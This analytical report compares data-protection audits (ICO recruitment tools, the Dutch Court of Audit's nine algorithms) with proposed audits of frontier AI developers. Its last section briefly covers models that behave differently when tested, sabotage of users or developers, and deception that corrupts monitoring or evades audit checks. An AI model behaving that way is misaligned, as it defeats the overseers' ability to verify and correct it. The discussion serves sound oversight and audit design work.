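The auditors also found that one provider with a large database of candidate profiles had tried to divide it into training, testing and validation sets, but it was unclear how the provider kept them apart. The ICO does not claim that the sets overlapped. If test profiles had also been used in training, the tool's test results would look too good. For example, a tool that correctly sorts 98 per cent of profiles it has already seen and 70 per cent of new ones would score 84 per cent on a test set split evenly between the two.

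The auditors could have checked for overlap by asking for the two lists of profile numbers and counting the matches. Instead, the ICO recommended that the provider keep the data separate. It also criticised the provider for splitting the profiles at random without checking whether they were representative. If older workers are rare in the database, a random split will leave them rare in all three sets.

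### The four-fifths rule

Many providers checked for bias with the four-fifths rule. It compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants that the tool selects:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

The ratio must be at least 0.8. If a tool selects 30 per cent of the men who apply and 21 per cent of the women, the ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70, so the tool fails. To pass, it would have to select at least 24 per cent of the women.

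The rule is easy to apply, but it ignores the size of the groups. If the figures come from 200 men and 100 women, the tool selected 60 men and 21 women. Even if the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, selection rates of 30 and 25 per cent would pass with a ratio of 0.83, but the tool would have selected 500 fewer women than men, a gap far too large for chance to explain.

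The rule also works poorly for tools that reject only a few people. A tool that lets through 99 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another passes with a ratio of 0.81, although it rejects 1 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second.

Passing doesn't mean the tool works, either. Software that picks 30 per cent of applicants by lottery would have an expected ratio of 1.00, so an auditor needs both the accuracy results and the selection rates, ideally for the same applicants.

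### Ethnicity guessed from a name

To calculate selection rates, a provider has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Several providers used software to estimate each applicant's gender and ethnicity, often from the applicant's name, instead of asking. The ICO found that these providers generally could not show that the estimates were accurate enough to detect bias.

Wrong guesses about applicants' groups can hide a gap in selection rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool selects 30 per cent of the 8,000 applicants in group A and 21 per cent of the 2,000 in group B. The software that guesses each applicant's group from their name puts 10 per cent of A into B and 30 per cent of B into A, and its mistakes are unrelated to whom the tool selects.

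| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, actual | 8,000 | 2,400 | 30.0% |
| Group B, actual | 2,000 | 420 | 21.0% |
| Group A, as guessed | 7,800 | 2,286 | 29.3% |
| Group B, as guessed | 2,200 | 534 | 24.3% |

The true ratio is 0.70, but the provider would calculate 0.83 and pass its own tool. More than a third of the people it counts as group B belong to group A, and they raise group B's apparent selection rate.

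The estimates were also limited to gender, ethnicity and age, and the software could distinguish only broad categories, such as "white", "black" and "Asian". A tool could treat disabled applicants badly without affecting any of these figures.

The law also requires an additional justification for using special category data, which includes ethnicity, even when it is guessed. Providers did not always have that justification, and applicants often did not know that their ethnicity was being guessed.

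The ICO prefers an optional survey of applicants. One provider of assessment games used the survey answers to check that its training and test sets were representative. It put the people who had not answered into a third set and also tested the tool on them. The ICO also mentions the equality data that employers collect on new hires, but warns that reusing them would probably break the rule against using data for a new purpose. These data also leave out the people the tool rejected, so they cannot be used to calculate a selection rate.

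One database provider let recruiters filter candidates by presumed gender and ethnicity, which the ICO considered unlikely to be fair or lawful. The provider had no bias tests of its own, and the outside firm it hired tested the tool only on artificial data.

### Human review by people who see only the selected

The tools were meant to support human decisions, and most providers had a person check outputs at some stage. Reviewers doing formal checks had training and knew how to record a problem, but those doing informal checks typically had no training and did not review consistently or thoroughly.

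One database provider did not review its search results. It relied on recruiters to report unsuitable suggestions, but had not made this clear to them or given them a way to do it. The ICO recommended quality checks and a feedback channel.

A feedback channel would help only with wrong suggestions, not with omissions. Recruiters can see when the tool suggests a chef for an accounting job, but not when it leaves out an accountant. The auditor should ask whether anyone regularly reads a random sample of the people the tool did not suggest. Some providers of grading tools came closer to this by checking a random sample of all grades as well as the grades recruiters had changed.

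The ICO also audited only the providers, but the decisive human review happens at the recruiter. An auditor at the provider can confirm that the contract and the training material forbid rejecting people on the score alone. To find out whether recruiters comply, the auditor would need records from them that show, for instance, how many applicants below a certain score they invited.

### Controller and processor

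Data protection law assigns duties according to two roles. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf and only on its instructions. A firm can be a controller for one activity and a processor for another.

Whether the provider of a recruitment tool is a controller or a processor depends largely on whether it trains the model for one recruiter or for all its customers. A provider that trains a separate version for each recruiter, using only data from that recruiter's candidates and following the recruiter's instructions, is probably a processor. A provider that combines all its customers' data to train one central model is the controller for that training, since future customers can hardly have controlled training that happened before they signed a contract.

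Several providers had wrongly classified themselves as processors. One had built a database of candidates and trained a search tool on it before it had any clients, but its contracts named the recruiters as controllers. Because the provider did not consider itself responsible, it had not identified a legal ground for building the database.

When roles are wrong or unclear, each firm may believe the other is doing a task that neither does. One provider's tool scored written interview answers, and its privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies for details, which referred them back to the provider's. In STPA, this is a control action that nobody provides. The provider and the recruiters could have found the gap by reading each other's policies.

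The same gap could affect accuracy. A provider may assume that recruiters will notice bad scores, while recruiters assume that the provider has tested the scores. The ICO recommends that recruiters ask for test results and for evidence of what the provider did about any problems. The working paper also suggests putting accuracy targets in the contract, which the recruiter could then enforce.

### What this kind of audit can show

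The auditors reviewed policies and procedures, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and read evidence such as design documents and management information. This method works well for failures that appear when someone compares documents with practice. One provider promised to delete profiles after a year but restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so a profile updated every six months would never have been deleted. Another provider had not reviewed its DPIAs since 2019, despite several significant changes to its tool, and relevant staff were not fully aware of the safeguards that should have been in place.

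The method is much weaker at showing whether a tool treats applicants correctly. The working paper has a column for testing, and the ICO's guide allows tests of controls, but the published account of the recruitment audits describes no case of auditors running a tool themselves. The findings on accuracy and bias therefore concern how providers tested their tools. An auditor can learn from a provider's records that the provider measured an impact ratio of 0.83, but cannot tell from that figure alone whether the true ratio is 0.70.

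One provider had a third party carry out 20 to 25 security assessments of its tool and infrastructure every year, which shows that outside testing is feasible. The findings on accuracy include no comparable testing.

The acceptance rate is weak evidence that the audits reduced harm. A firm that has invited the regulator in, pays nothing for the audit and isn't required to follow the advice has little reason to reject it. The firms also rated the audits 9.0 out of 10 for helping them reduce privacy risks, but that measures their satisfaction. The ICO published no comparison of error rates or selection rates before and after the audits, and its follow-up confirmed only that certain firms had started work. Firms with more serious problems could presumably have declined to take part, so the results may be better than they would be for the whole industry.

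Outsiders can check little of this. When someone requested the 42 advisory notes, the ICO released only part of the information, according to its log entry *IC-343033-J1V7* (2024). In June 2026 it also released only part of the information sought in *IC-520660-G9P6* (2026), a request about the recruitment audits and complaints over fully automated decisions.

The auditors could have tested the tools that score CVs without much extra work. They could submit 500 CVs twice, changing only the names, and compare the number selected each time. If the tool selects 150 under one set of names and 105 under the other, the ratio is 0.70. This test doesn't require guessing anyone's ethnicity, and repeating it six months later would show whether the provider's changes had made a difference. It would miss bias from other details, such as career breaks or the name of a school. To find that, the auditors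 would need the selection rates of real applicants who had stated their own group.

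## The Dutch Court of Audit's review of nine government algorithms

A national audit office has a wider remit than a privacy regulator. It checks whether the government spends money and carries out policy properly, so it can examine anything about an algorithm that affects either. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) audited nine algorithms that public bodies were using. Its report, *Algoritmes getoetst*, found that three met the court's basic requirements and six did not (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022).

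### How the Court chose the nine

The Court started with a list of algorithms it had compiled for an earlier study and added cases from its own audit teams, the national ombudsman, a research institute and the press. It picked algorithms that strongly affect people or businesses and that it thought were most likely to be used irresponsibly. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex technology.

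| Algorithm | Type | Result | Main shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic fines: finds the address for a number plate | Data exchange | Met | |
| Welfare: sends municipalities signals for checking payments | Data exchange | Met | |
| Driving licences: helps assess medical fitness | Decision tree | Met | |
| Housing benefit: helps assess applications | Decision tree | Not met | IT controls |
| State pension: helps assess applications | Decision tree | Not met | IT controls |
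| COVID-19 support for businesses: sorts applications by risk | Risk model | Not met | IT controls |
| Migration: searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Search function | Not met | Outsourcing, IT controls |
| Passport photos: checks their quality | Image recognition | Not met | Outsourcing, bias, no DPIA, IT controls |
| Police: forecasts where and when crime is likely | Learning algorithm | Not met | Bias, no DPIA, surplus data, IT controls |

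Because the Court looked for risky cases, it warns against drawing conclusions about the government as a whole. The six failures out of nine can't be used as a failure rate for all Dutch government algorithms.

Every algorithm also had to be in use, which excluded two that the Court had first selected. One was a risk model at the benefits office that used applicants' nationality. The Dutch data protection authority had found this discriminatory, and the office stopped using the model in July 2020. Auditing the old model's records would have been a good test of whether the Court's method could detect a failure that another authority had already established.

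### Five perspectives and 63 questions

The Court first set out its audit framework in *Understanding algorithms* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021). The framework has five perspectives. Four of them contain 63 risks in total, each paired with a question for the auditor. For the fifth, ethics, the Court wrote no separate questions but linked ethical principles such as fairness to questions in the other four.

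The table gives one risk for each perspective, with the question reworded as a control:

| Perspective | Questions | Risk | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 8 | Outside experts build the algorithm and leave with the knowledge | Written agreements with outside parties |
| Model and data | 24 | The algorithm does not process data as designed | Checks that compare what goes in with what comes out |
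| Privacy | 15 | The organisation collects more personal data than it needs | Data minimisation |
| IT controls | 16 | Someone gains unlawful access to the algorithm | Changing access rights when an employee leaves or changes jobs |
| Ethics | None of its own | A computer decides and nobody can intervene | Compliance with the law on automated decisions |

The auditors judged the controls from documents, interviews and what they saw during the interviews. They rated each control effective, partly effective or ineffective. If a control was ineffective, they rated the remaining risk high by default, but could lower that rating if the context or another safeguard justified it. At least two people made each assessment, and the organisation could reply with more documents before the team finalised it.

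An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on at least one important element. The published chart groups medium and high risks together, so readers cannot tell how close an algorithm came to passing.

### Traffic fines

When a speed camera records a number plate, the agency that collects fines needs the name and address of the vehicle's registered owner. Its algorithm gets them from the national vehicle authority's data. If the algorithm links the plate to the wrong person, that person gets the fine.

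The collection agency depends on data from the vehicle authority, and the Court found that it had controls for this. A written agreement sets the quality of service the authority must provide, and the agency regularly monitors availability, performance and disruptions. The agency also had access rights, software changes and backups under control.

The Algemene Rekenkamer concludes that fines can reach the right people efficiently, but does not report how many went to the wrong address. The agency could estimate that number by counting the objections it upholds on the grounds that the recipient had already sold the car.

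### Crime forecasts

The police's Criminality Anticipation System (CAS) calculated where and when the risk of crime was high, so that officers could plan their work. The Court found that the police did not check the forecasts for bias, had not carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and had collected nationality data that they did not use in the calculations.

The Court worried that if the police had checked some neighbourhoods more intensively in the past, the historical data would contain more recorded crime there, and the system would forecast more crime there. In 2026 the justice minister said, in answers published by the lower house of parliament, that the data came from crimes reported by citizens and businesses and, until 2022, also from neighbourhood statistics such as income and age (*Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, Tweede Kamer, 2026).

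If he is right, past police checks matter less than the Court feared, but a bias can still arise because people in some areas report a smaller share of crimes than people in others. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 burglaries a year, and residents report 80 in one and 50 in the other. A system trained on the reports will rate the risk in the first neighbourhood 60 per cent higher. Surveying residents about all burglaries, reported or not, would reveal the difference in reporting.

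The police rejected much of the audit in an annex to the interior ministry's letter to the Court, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022). They argued that CAS made forecasts about areas and no decisions about individuals, so the Court had wrongly made it look high-risk. They considered a DPIA unnecessary for the same reason, and said that a person always checked the results. However, they had started to block certain data on arrival instead of removing them later.

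The police also objected that the Court had applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, when a separate Dutch law governs police data. The government later told the Tweede Kamer (2022) that nobody could predict whether an audit under the correct law would have had a different outcome. The police's objection is fair for the privacy findings, but the lack of bias checks would be a problem under either law.

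The Court called the police's response worrying and suggested that the responsible minister ask them to deal with the risks. In February 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that the police had quietly stopped using CAS. The minister explained that its exact operational value was unclear, that it no longer met current standards, and that fixing it would take more effort than it was worth. He credited the police's own quality reviews, part of a programme that had begun about two years after the Court's report. The audit may have contributed, but he didn't say so in his answer.

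He added that the police had received no signs of actual discrimination, although Amnesty International had warned of the risk. The lack of signs is weak evidence that there was no discrimination, because residents who see more patrols in their street cannot know whether the patrols were based on a forecast.

### What a privacy audit would have missed

All nine algorithms used personal data, and seven had a DPIA for the algorithm itself or the process around it. An auditor who looked only at privacy would have found fault with the police and the photo agency but would have found much less wrong with the others. The clearest example is the state pension algorithm, which failed because of its IT controls even though the Court found no privacy shortcomings in it.

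The six bodies that failed did not know whether only the right employees could see the data or change the algorithm. If someone alters one line of a pension program, thousands of people may get the wrong amount without any personal data leaking. An audit with the ICO's toolkit would probably have caught the access problem too, since the toolkit covers security. A data-protection audit therefore misses less when the auditor interprets data protection broadly.

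The three algorithms that passed were also the three with good IT controls, so an audit of IT controls alone would have passed and failed the same algorithms as the whole framework. The other perspectives mainly revealed additional causes of failure, such as poor outsourcing agreements.

One agency had outsourced the development and management of its algorithm for checking passport photos, and the contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. According to the Court's English summary, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022), the agency could not independently verify that the algorithm assessed photos correctly. The agency did not know which characteristics of a photo the algorithm used, and would not have known if the algorithm rejected photos of people from some countries more often.

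The agency carried out a DPIA after the audit. It replied that the algorithm checks only how the face is positioned and cropped, that a person can overrule it, and that nobody had complained. But software can find the edges of some faces less reliably than others, even if nobody intends it. Someone whose photo is rejected will probably have another one taken, so the lack of complaints proves little. Without seeing the supplier's code, the agency could compare how often the algorithm rejects photos of people with different skin tones, using photos that trained staff had already accepted.

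The Court also found that organisations processing large numbers of cases often assumed everything was fine if the system reported no errors, a problem that is easy to overlook in a privacy audit. If a system receives 10,000 applications and drops ten without reporting an error, only someone who compares the number of applications with the number of decisions will notice.

### All six stayed in use

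The state secretary for digitalisation asked the ministries' own IT and privacy officers whether the bodies could responsibly keep using the six algorithms while fixing them. Their answers satisfied her, and all six stayed in use. The officers work for the organisations they were assessing, so their answers are no substitute for a second audit.

Several bodies disputed the findings. The benefits office said that its general systems for access, changes and backups also protected the housing benefit algorithm, but the Court wanted protection aimed specifically at the algorithm. The pension agency replied that the framework was designed mainly for self-learning systems, whereas its own program follows fixed rules. It also said that a person reviews every rejection, but that review doesn't help people the program approves for too low an amount.

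The migration department considered its risks acceptable and promised to bring its IT up to the government's security standard by the end of 2022. It argued that without the search function, officials could only find exact matches and might register the same person twice. The Court found this response as worrying as the police's response.

### What the Court left untested

The Court's staff saw most of the models and could explain in broad terms how they worked, but the report gives no error rate for any of the nine. Of the twelve elements in the chart of results, only two concern the model and its data, and both are about bias. The chart covers performance under monitoring, which is one of the governance elements. An algorithm could therefore pass without anyone measuring how often it was right.

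The COVID-19 support scheme used a risk model to approve low-risk applications automatically, and officials checked the rest. The agency noted in its reply that the Court had rated its model and data controls fully effective. But the Court also reported that nobody had analysed the differences between applications and awards, so it was unclear whether the decisions were correct.

The auditors could have asked officials to reassess 300 randomly chosen automatic approvals. If the officials found no mistakes, the true error rate would very probably be below 1 per cent. If they found 15, it would be around 5 per cent, and the agency would have a reason to check more applications by hand.

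### A shared white paper and later audits

In November 2020, the Court and the audit offices of Finland, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom published a white paper on auditing machine learning in government, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020). They based it on earlier software audits, pilot audits of AI and scientific findings, as the German office explains in *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bundesrechnungshof). The paper includes a catalogue that auditors can use in their work.

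*How to audit artificial intelligence models*, by the British National Audit Office, summarises some of the main risks. One risk in model development is that developers often try to maximise a numerical score and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. A risk in project management is that the people who build a model rarely own it within the decision-making process, and the owners may not communicate their requirements.

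The Court's auditors later found the same communication problem in practice. The Court has included AI in its annual audits since 2022. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by two of its staff, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, describes development teams that worked in isolation. The teams did not always learn what the organisation needed, and lawyers and managers could not always use what the developers told them. One organisation was trying to finish more than fifty DPIAs with a small team.

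Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen also report that organisations have documented their data processing much better since the audits. They are describing the effect of their own employer's work, and better documentation does not necessarily lead to fewer wrong decisions.

In October 2024, the Court published a count of AI systems across the government. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that 70 departments and agencies were using them, and that 82 of the systems had regulatory and compliance roles. The organisations classed most of their systems as minimal risk, but the Court warned that even these could harm privacy. According to NL Times, most organisations used no more than three systems, while the police used 23.

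### When the records are missing

Some systems cannot be fully audited because the evidence no longer exists or nobody recorded it. In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) encountered both problems when they tried an audit procedure on two systems.

The first system recommends settings for a safety component that moves a heavy object, and an engineer chooses one of them. It was almost ready for the market, and the auditors could no longer get the actual data or all the models from its development. The system also did not log which setting the engineer chose, so nobody could tell whether engineers thought about the list or simply took the top recommendation.

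Benbouzid and colleagues recommended logging the engineers' choices and sometimes showing the list in a different order. If engineers still pick the top entry when a better one is in third place, they are relying on the system too much. The auditors also wanted the developers to document the acceptable level of performance. They made no recommendations on privacy, because the system collected no new data and already complied with the GDPR. A privacy audit alone would have missed the incomplete safety documentation.

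The second system was the camera software of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with tasks such as rehabilitation exercises. The software reads the patient's face and stops the exercise if it detects pain. GARMI was still at the research stage, and the project did not yet have enough records on its data and models for a full audit. But the auditors could list what the developers needed to document, including how the processing of faces and body movements complies with the GDPR.

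Both pilots took place within the consortium developing the procedure, so they were not independent audits. They showed where evidence was missing but did not measure how well either system worked.

The auditors marked the steps they had covered on a diagram of the lifecycle, and they suggest using the share of steps covered to measure how complete an audit is. But they use yellow in the text for steps that were not relevant, and in the captions for steps that should have been there but were missing. An auditor needs to distinguish the two, because only a missing step is a finding.

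The Court was stricter about missing evidence, which it counted against the organisations it audited. The photo agency and the migration department had outsourced their algorithms and either supplied no information about the IT controls or could not adequately show that the controls worked. Counting this against them gives organisations a reason to keep records. An auditor who instead leaves steps that lack evidence out of the assessment may reward organisations that keep no records.

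Benbouzid and colleagues propose checking, before planning an audit, whether the system can be audited. For the calibration system, that check could have meant reconstructing one recommendation from the previous month, with the model version, the data behind it and the setting the engineer chose. The developers would have discovered the missing log within a day, in time to add it before the launch.

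## Data-protection audit methods applied to frontier AI developers

An auditor at a frontier AI developer could ask for much the same records as the ICO and the Dutch Court did, such as policies, change logs and meeting minutes. Some of the methods for examining them work in any organisation that has procedures. Others depend on the law that a privacy regulator enforces, and there is no equivalent law for safety yet.

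Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, adapted the professional standards of internal auditors to frontier AI developers. An internal audit team belongs to the company but reports to its board, so it does not answer to the managers whose work it examines. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have a reason to set one up, because they must assign responsibility for assuring the board that they manage the largest risks adequately. The paper reports no trial at a developer, and its worked examples are illustrations, so it can show whether audit methods fit this kind of company but not whether they would prevent harm.

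### Reasonable assurance

Auditors cannot guarantee that nothing will go wrong. They give "reasonable assurance" when they have enough suitable evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and "limited assurance" when they could see or do less. Gomez and colleagues add that reasonable assurance requires a minimum level of access. An auditor who gets less should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gaps affect the conclusions.

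Suppose a developer has a rule that no model goes on sale until its filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. An auditor who sees only the rule and a summary of the tests can report that nothing in them looks wrong, which is limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also read the full test logs, question the testers and rerun some of the tests.

Gomez and colleagues list 13 kinds of evidence for reasonable assurance, spread over five stages of the lifecycle. The table gives one for each stage:

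| Stage | Evidence | Test of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Unredacted minutes of the board and risk committee | Did any launch go ahead despite recorded, unresolved safety concerns? |
| Data governance | Logs of the content that filters removed from the training data | Did the filters remove known kinds of harmful content? |
| Model development | Saved copies of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Is the model in use the one that went through the safety tests? |
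| Pre-deployment evaluation | Full reports from testers who tried to make the model misbehave | Do the repairs fix the cause, or only block the prompts that worked? |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Incident reports | Did each incident lead to suitable changes in the model, the controls or the policy? |

To check the weights, the auditor computes a hash of the tested model and of the model in use. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any number in the file changes. If the two hashes differ, the developer is running a model it may never have tested. The test is quick and its result is hard to dispute.

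Matching hashes show that the weights are the same, but the same weights can behave differently if the instructions, tools or filters around them change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls these changes configuration drift. For example, an assistant that could only read files during the safety tests but can delete them in the finished product would pass the hash test. The auditor should therefore compare the settings as well.

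Checking the minutes takes longer. The auditor lists every launch in the past year, reads the minutes from the weeks before each one, and looks for a record of how the company resolved each concern. If a researcher objected on 3 May that the cyberattack tests were incomplete, and the model went on sale on 10 May with no further entry, the auditor has a finding, whether or not the model has caused harm. But a company that keeps poor minutes would pass, so the auditor should also ask the people who ran the tests whether they raised concerns that the minutes omit.

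One of the 13 items is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Gomez and colleagues pair it with a test of whether the developer answered requests to delete personal data on time, which is useful but checks a different control. To test the DPIA itself, the auditor would pick some of the measures promised in it and find out whether anyone carried them out.

The five stages also skip from tests before launch to monitoring after launch, although Gomez and colleagues themselves warn that a model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it. They omit retirement too, even though a thief can still run a stolen model after the developer withdraws it.

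### Seven methods and their safety counterparts

| Data-protection method | Safety counterpart | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow map | Inventory of models, computing hardware and permissions | In part |
| Impact assessment before use | Safety case before internal use | In part |
| Row linking control, risk and evidence | The same row, with a safety risk | Whole |
| Document review with interviews | The same, for decisions that people make | Whole, but cannot replace tests of the model |
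| Sampling of records | Sampling of logs and repeated test runs | In part; fails for rare, severe failures |
| Priority ratings | Ratings based on severity of harm | Not at all |
| Follow-up | Repeat tests on every new version | In part |

### The data-flow map

A data-flow map traces personal data from collection to deletion, including every supplier that receives a copy. A safety auditor needs a similar map of everything through which a developer could cause harm. It would list every model, including unreleased ones, and show where copies of the weights are stored and which tools and passwords each agent can use.

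Without one, an auditor may examine only the system with the best controls. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. A company might have good controls on its public chatbot while an internal version of the same model runs with wider permissions and fewer filters.

Gomez and colleagues work backwards from a harm to identify what to audit. In one example, an outsider uses a model for a catastrophic cyberattack. The audit covers each step on the path to that harm: the test of the model's hacking ability, the launch decision, the filter on its outputs, the monitoring of its users and the incident team.

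Auditors of frontier AI developers can use the tracing method from privacy audits, but they need a different starting point. A privacy auditor starts with personal data and follows it, and an agent that controls a pumping station may not handle any.

Checking that the map is complete is also harder. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the auditor compares the developer's total chip use with the amount used for the listed models. If the chips ran for 10 million hours in a quarter and the listed models account for 8.5 million, the remaining 1.5 million could be small experiments or an undisclosed training run. They concede that this is technically difficult, and they expect auditors to take the company's figures on trust in all but the most thorough audits.

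### The impact assessment before use

In AI safety, the closest counterpart to a DPIA is the safety case. Both describe a planned use, its risks and the measures against them, and an auditor can later compare either with what the company did.

A company must finish its data protection impact assessment before it starts processing personal data. Many AI safety checks are timed for public release, which is too late if the model has already been writing code inside the company for two months. The developer should have a safety case ready before staff start using the model, and should revise it when the model gains new abilities or permissions.

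The evidence in a safety case is also less certain than the evidence in a DPIA. Someone writing a DPIA can usually find out which data a system will use by asking the people who designed it. Developers don't design a language model's hacking ability, so they have to measure it, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. An auditor therefore has to check whether the measurements support the safety case's conclusion, even if every section is filled in.

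### The row linking control, risk and evidence

The ICO's row format can be used unchanged for AI developers because nothing in its layout depends on personal data. In a row for the hash test, the control is a check that the company runs only models it has tested, the risk is that an untested model goes into use, and the evidence is the pair of hashes.

Unlike the ICO's workbook, the plan by Gomez and colleagues starts from a risk and derives the controls from the path to harm, but its evidence table has no column for the risk and no pass mark. An auditor who compares 40 incidents with the company's responses needs to know beforehand how many poor responses would show that the control is ineffective.

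### Document review with interviews

Reading documents and questioning staff work as well for safety decisions as for privacy decisions. An auditor can use these methods to find out who approved a launch, what they knew and whether anyone could have stopped it. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest kind and expect the findings to stay valid longest, because companies change their decision-making structures less often than their models.

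The method has a familiar weakness, which Gomez and colleagues illustrate with the 2017 data breach at Equifax, an American credit agency. Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but attackers exploited known software flaws that it had not fixed. The policies would have reassured an auditor who did not also check a list of installed software updates, which would have revealed the problem.

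Documents can give evidence about how a model's behaviour was tested, but they cannot replace the tests. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, once reviewed how OpenAI had checked whether someone could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b to do dangerous things. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR worked from descriptions of the procedure and neither had the weights nor ran its own tests. Such a review can find flaws in a test's design but not mistakes in how it was carried out.

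METR used a broader mix of evidence to review Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage their users or developer. It drew on written answers, interviews and a checklist, and rated the evidence as strong in some places and limited in others. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits of a frontier developer and place it at the lowest of their assurance levels.

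### Sampling

Suppose a developer received 10,000 requests to delete personal data last year. An auditor draws 300 at random and finds that the developer answered all of them on time. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that at most about 100 of the 10,000 requests (1 per cent) were late. The developer can still answer any late requests, and the harm from each delay is usually small.

The same arithmetic is much less comforting when an auditor tests an agent. If the agent fails in a share *p* of its tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

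(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. At that rate, an agent given a million tasks would fail about 10,000 times. That may be tolerable if a failure is a badly formatted table, but hardly if it is a deleted customer database. To lower this upper limit to one failure in a million tasks, the auditor would need about three million runs without a failure.

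The runs also have to be independent. If the auditor gives the agent 30 different tasks ten times each, and the agent always does the same thing on the same task, the 300 runs provide only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is then 9.5 per cent.

Above all, the bound applies only to the kind of use that the auditor sampled. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that people use the same model in different ways, with teachers asking for lesson plans and programmers for code, and that their behaviour changes over time. Suppose none of the 300 test tasks gave the agent an administrator's password, but after launch a tenth of tasks do, and the agent fails in a fifth of those. The overall failure rate is then at least 2 per cent, or 20,000 per million tasks, which is twice the bound.

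Vadlamani and colleagues propose to treat auditing as continuous statistical monitoring of a system in use. Sampling real logs solves the problem of changing use because the sample changes too. But it finds failures only after they happen, and Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that the correct answers may arrive late or never.

Sampling is therefore a sound way to check whether staff reviewed alarms or followed the launch procedure, but it provides only weak evidence that a model will almost never do something disastrous. An auditor learns more about that risk by deliberately searching for failures and by testing controls outside the model. If separate software blocks every deletion that a person has not approved, the safety of the database depends much less on how often the agent fails.

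### Priority ratings

The ICO's priorities cannot be applied to audits of frontier AI developers, because the highest ones depend on the risk of breaking data protection law. A model could give a stranger working instructions for a poison without putting anyone's personal data at risk.

Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding in which an auditor reports that a developer's incident logs contain too little of the conversation to investigate what went wrong, because the company had deleted the data under its normal retention rules. They rate this a medium risk and recommend keeping flagged conversations longer, for example 90 days. A privacy auditor might well have praised the prompt deletion. The two auditors would need to agree on a short list of conversations to keep and a date for deleting them.

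Replacing legal risk with a safety score brings back the problems of the risk priority number. In the sample register, the theft of a model's weights by a foreign state and help with weapons of mass destruction both score 15, while a test that misses a dangerous ability scores only 10. If the test misses the ability, the developer has no sound basis for the score of 15. A missed ability should therefore have at least the same priority as the worst danger the test could fail to detect.

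A workable scale would start with severity. In the hip-fracture procedure, auditors name outcomes that must never occur, and a developer could do the same. Any finding that such an outcome is still possible would then get top priority, however unlikely the outcome seems.

### Follow-up

Under the plan by Gomez and colleagues, every finding has an owner and a date, and the auditor needs evidence before closing it. This works for a missing policy or an untrained team but less well for a model, because the developer may soon replace the version it repaired.

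Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days. An auditor who returns after a year could find that the company has replaced the model three times. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases. More frequent full audits would also take more time from the safety staff whose work they examine.

Brundage and colleagues suggest scheduling audits according to how fast the subject of each audit changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happens, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously. An audit conclusion would lapse after an important change. There is not yet an agreed definition of an important change, and a company that pays for audits has an incentive to prefer a high threshold. The auditor could make the rule concrete by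 keeping the tests used for each closed finding and requiring the developer to pass them again before every release.

### Four levels of assurance

Gomez and colleagues distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits by outsiders, with rough cost estimates that they describe as highly uncertain:

| Level | Duration | Cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
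|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
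| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. The two highest levels needed more research.

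The levels state how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-2, the auditor reproduces some of the company's tests but assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Reasonable assurance leaves that assumption unstated. An internal auditor with access to every model and all meeting minutes could have better evidence than an external auditor at AAL-2, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit alone independent enough to be credible.

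Gomez and colleagues consider co-sourcing a compromise, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can stay with the internal auditors, while the specialists work from verified answers to their questions. This protects trade secrets but makes the specialists depend on a company employee for the most important evidence.

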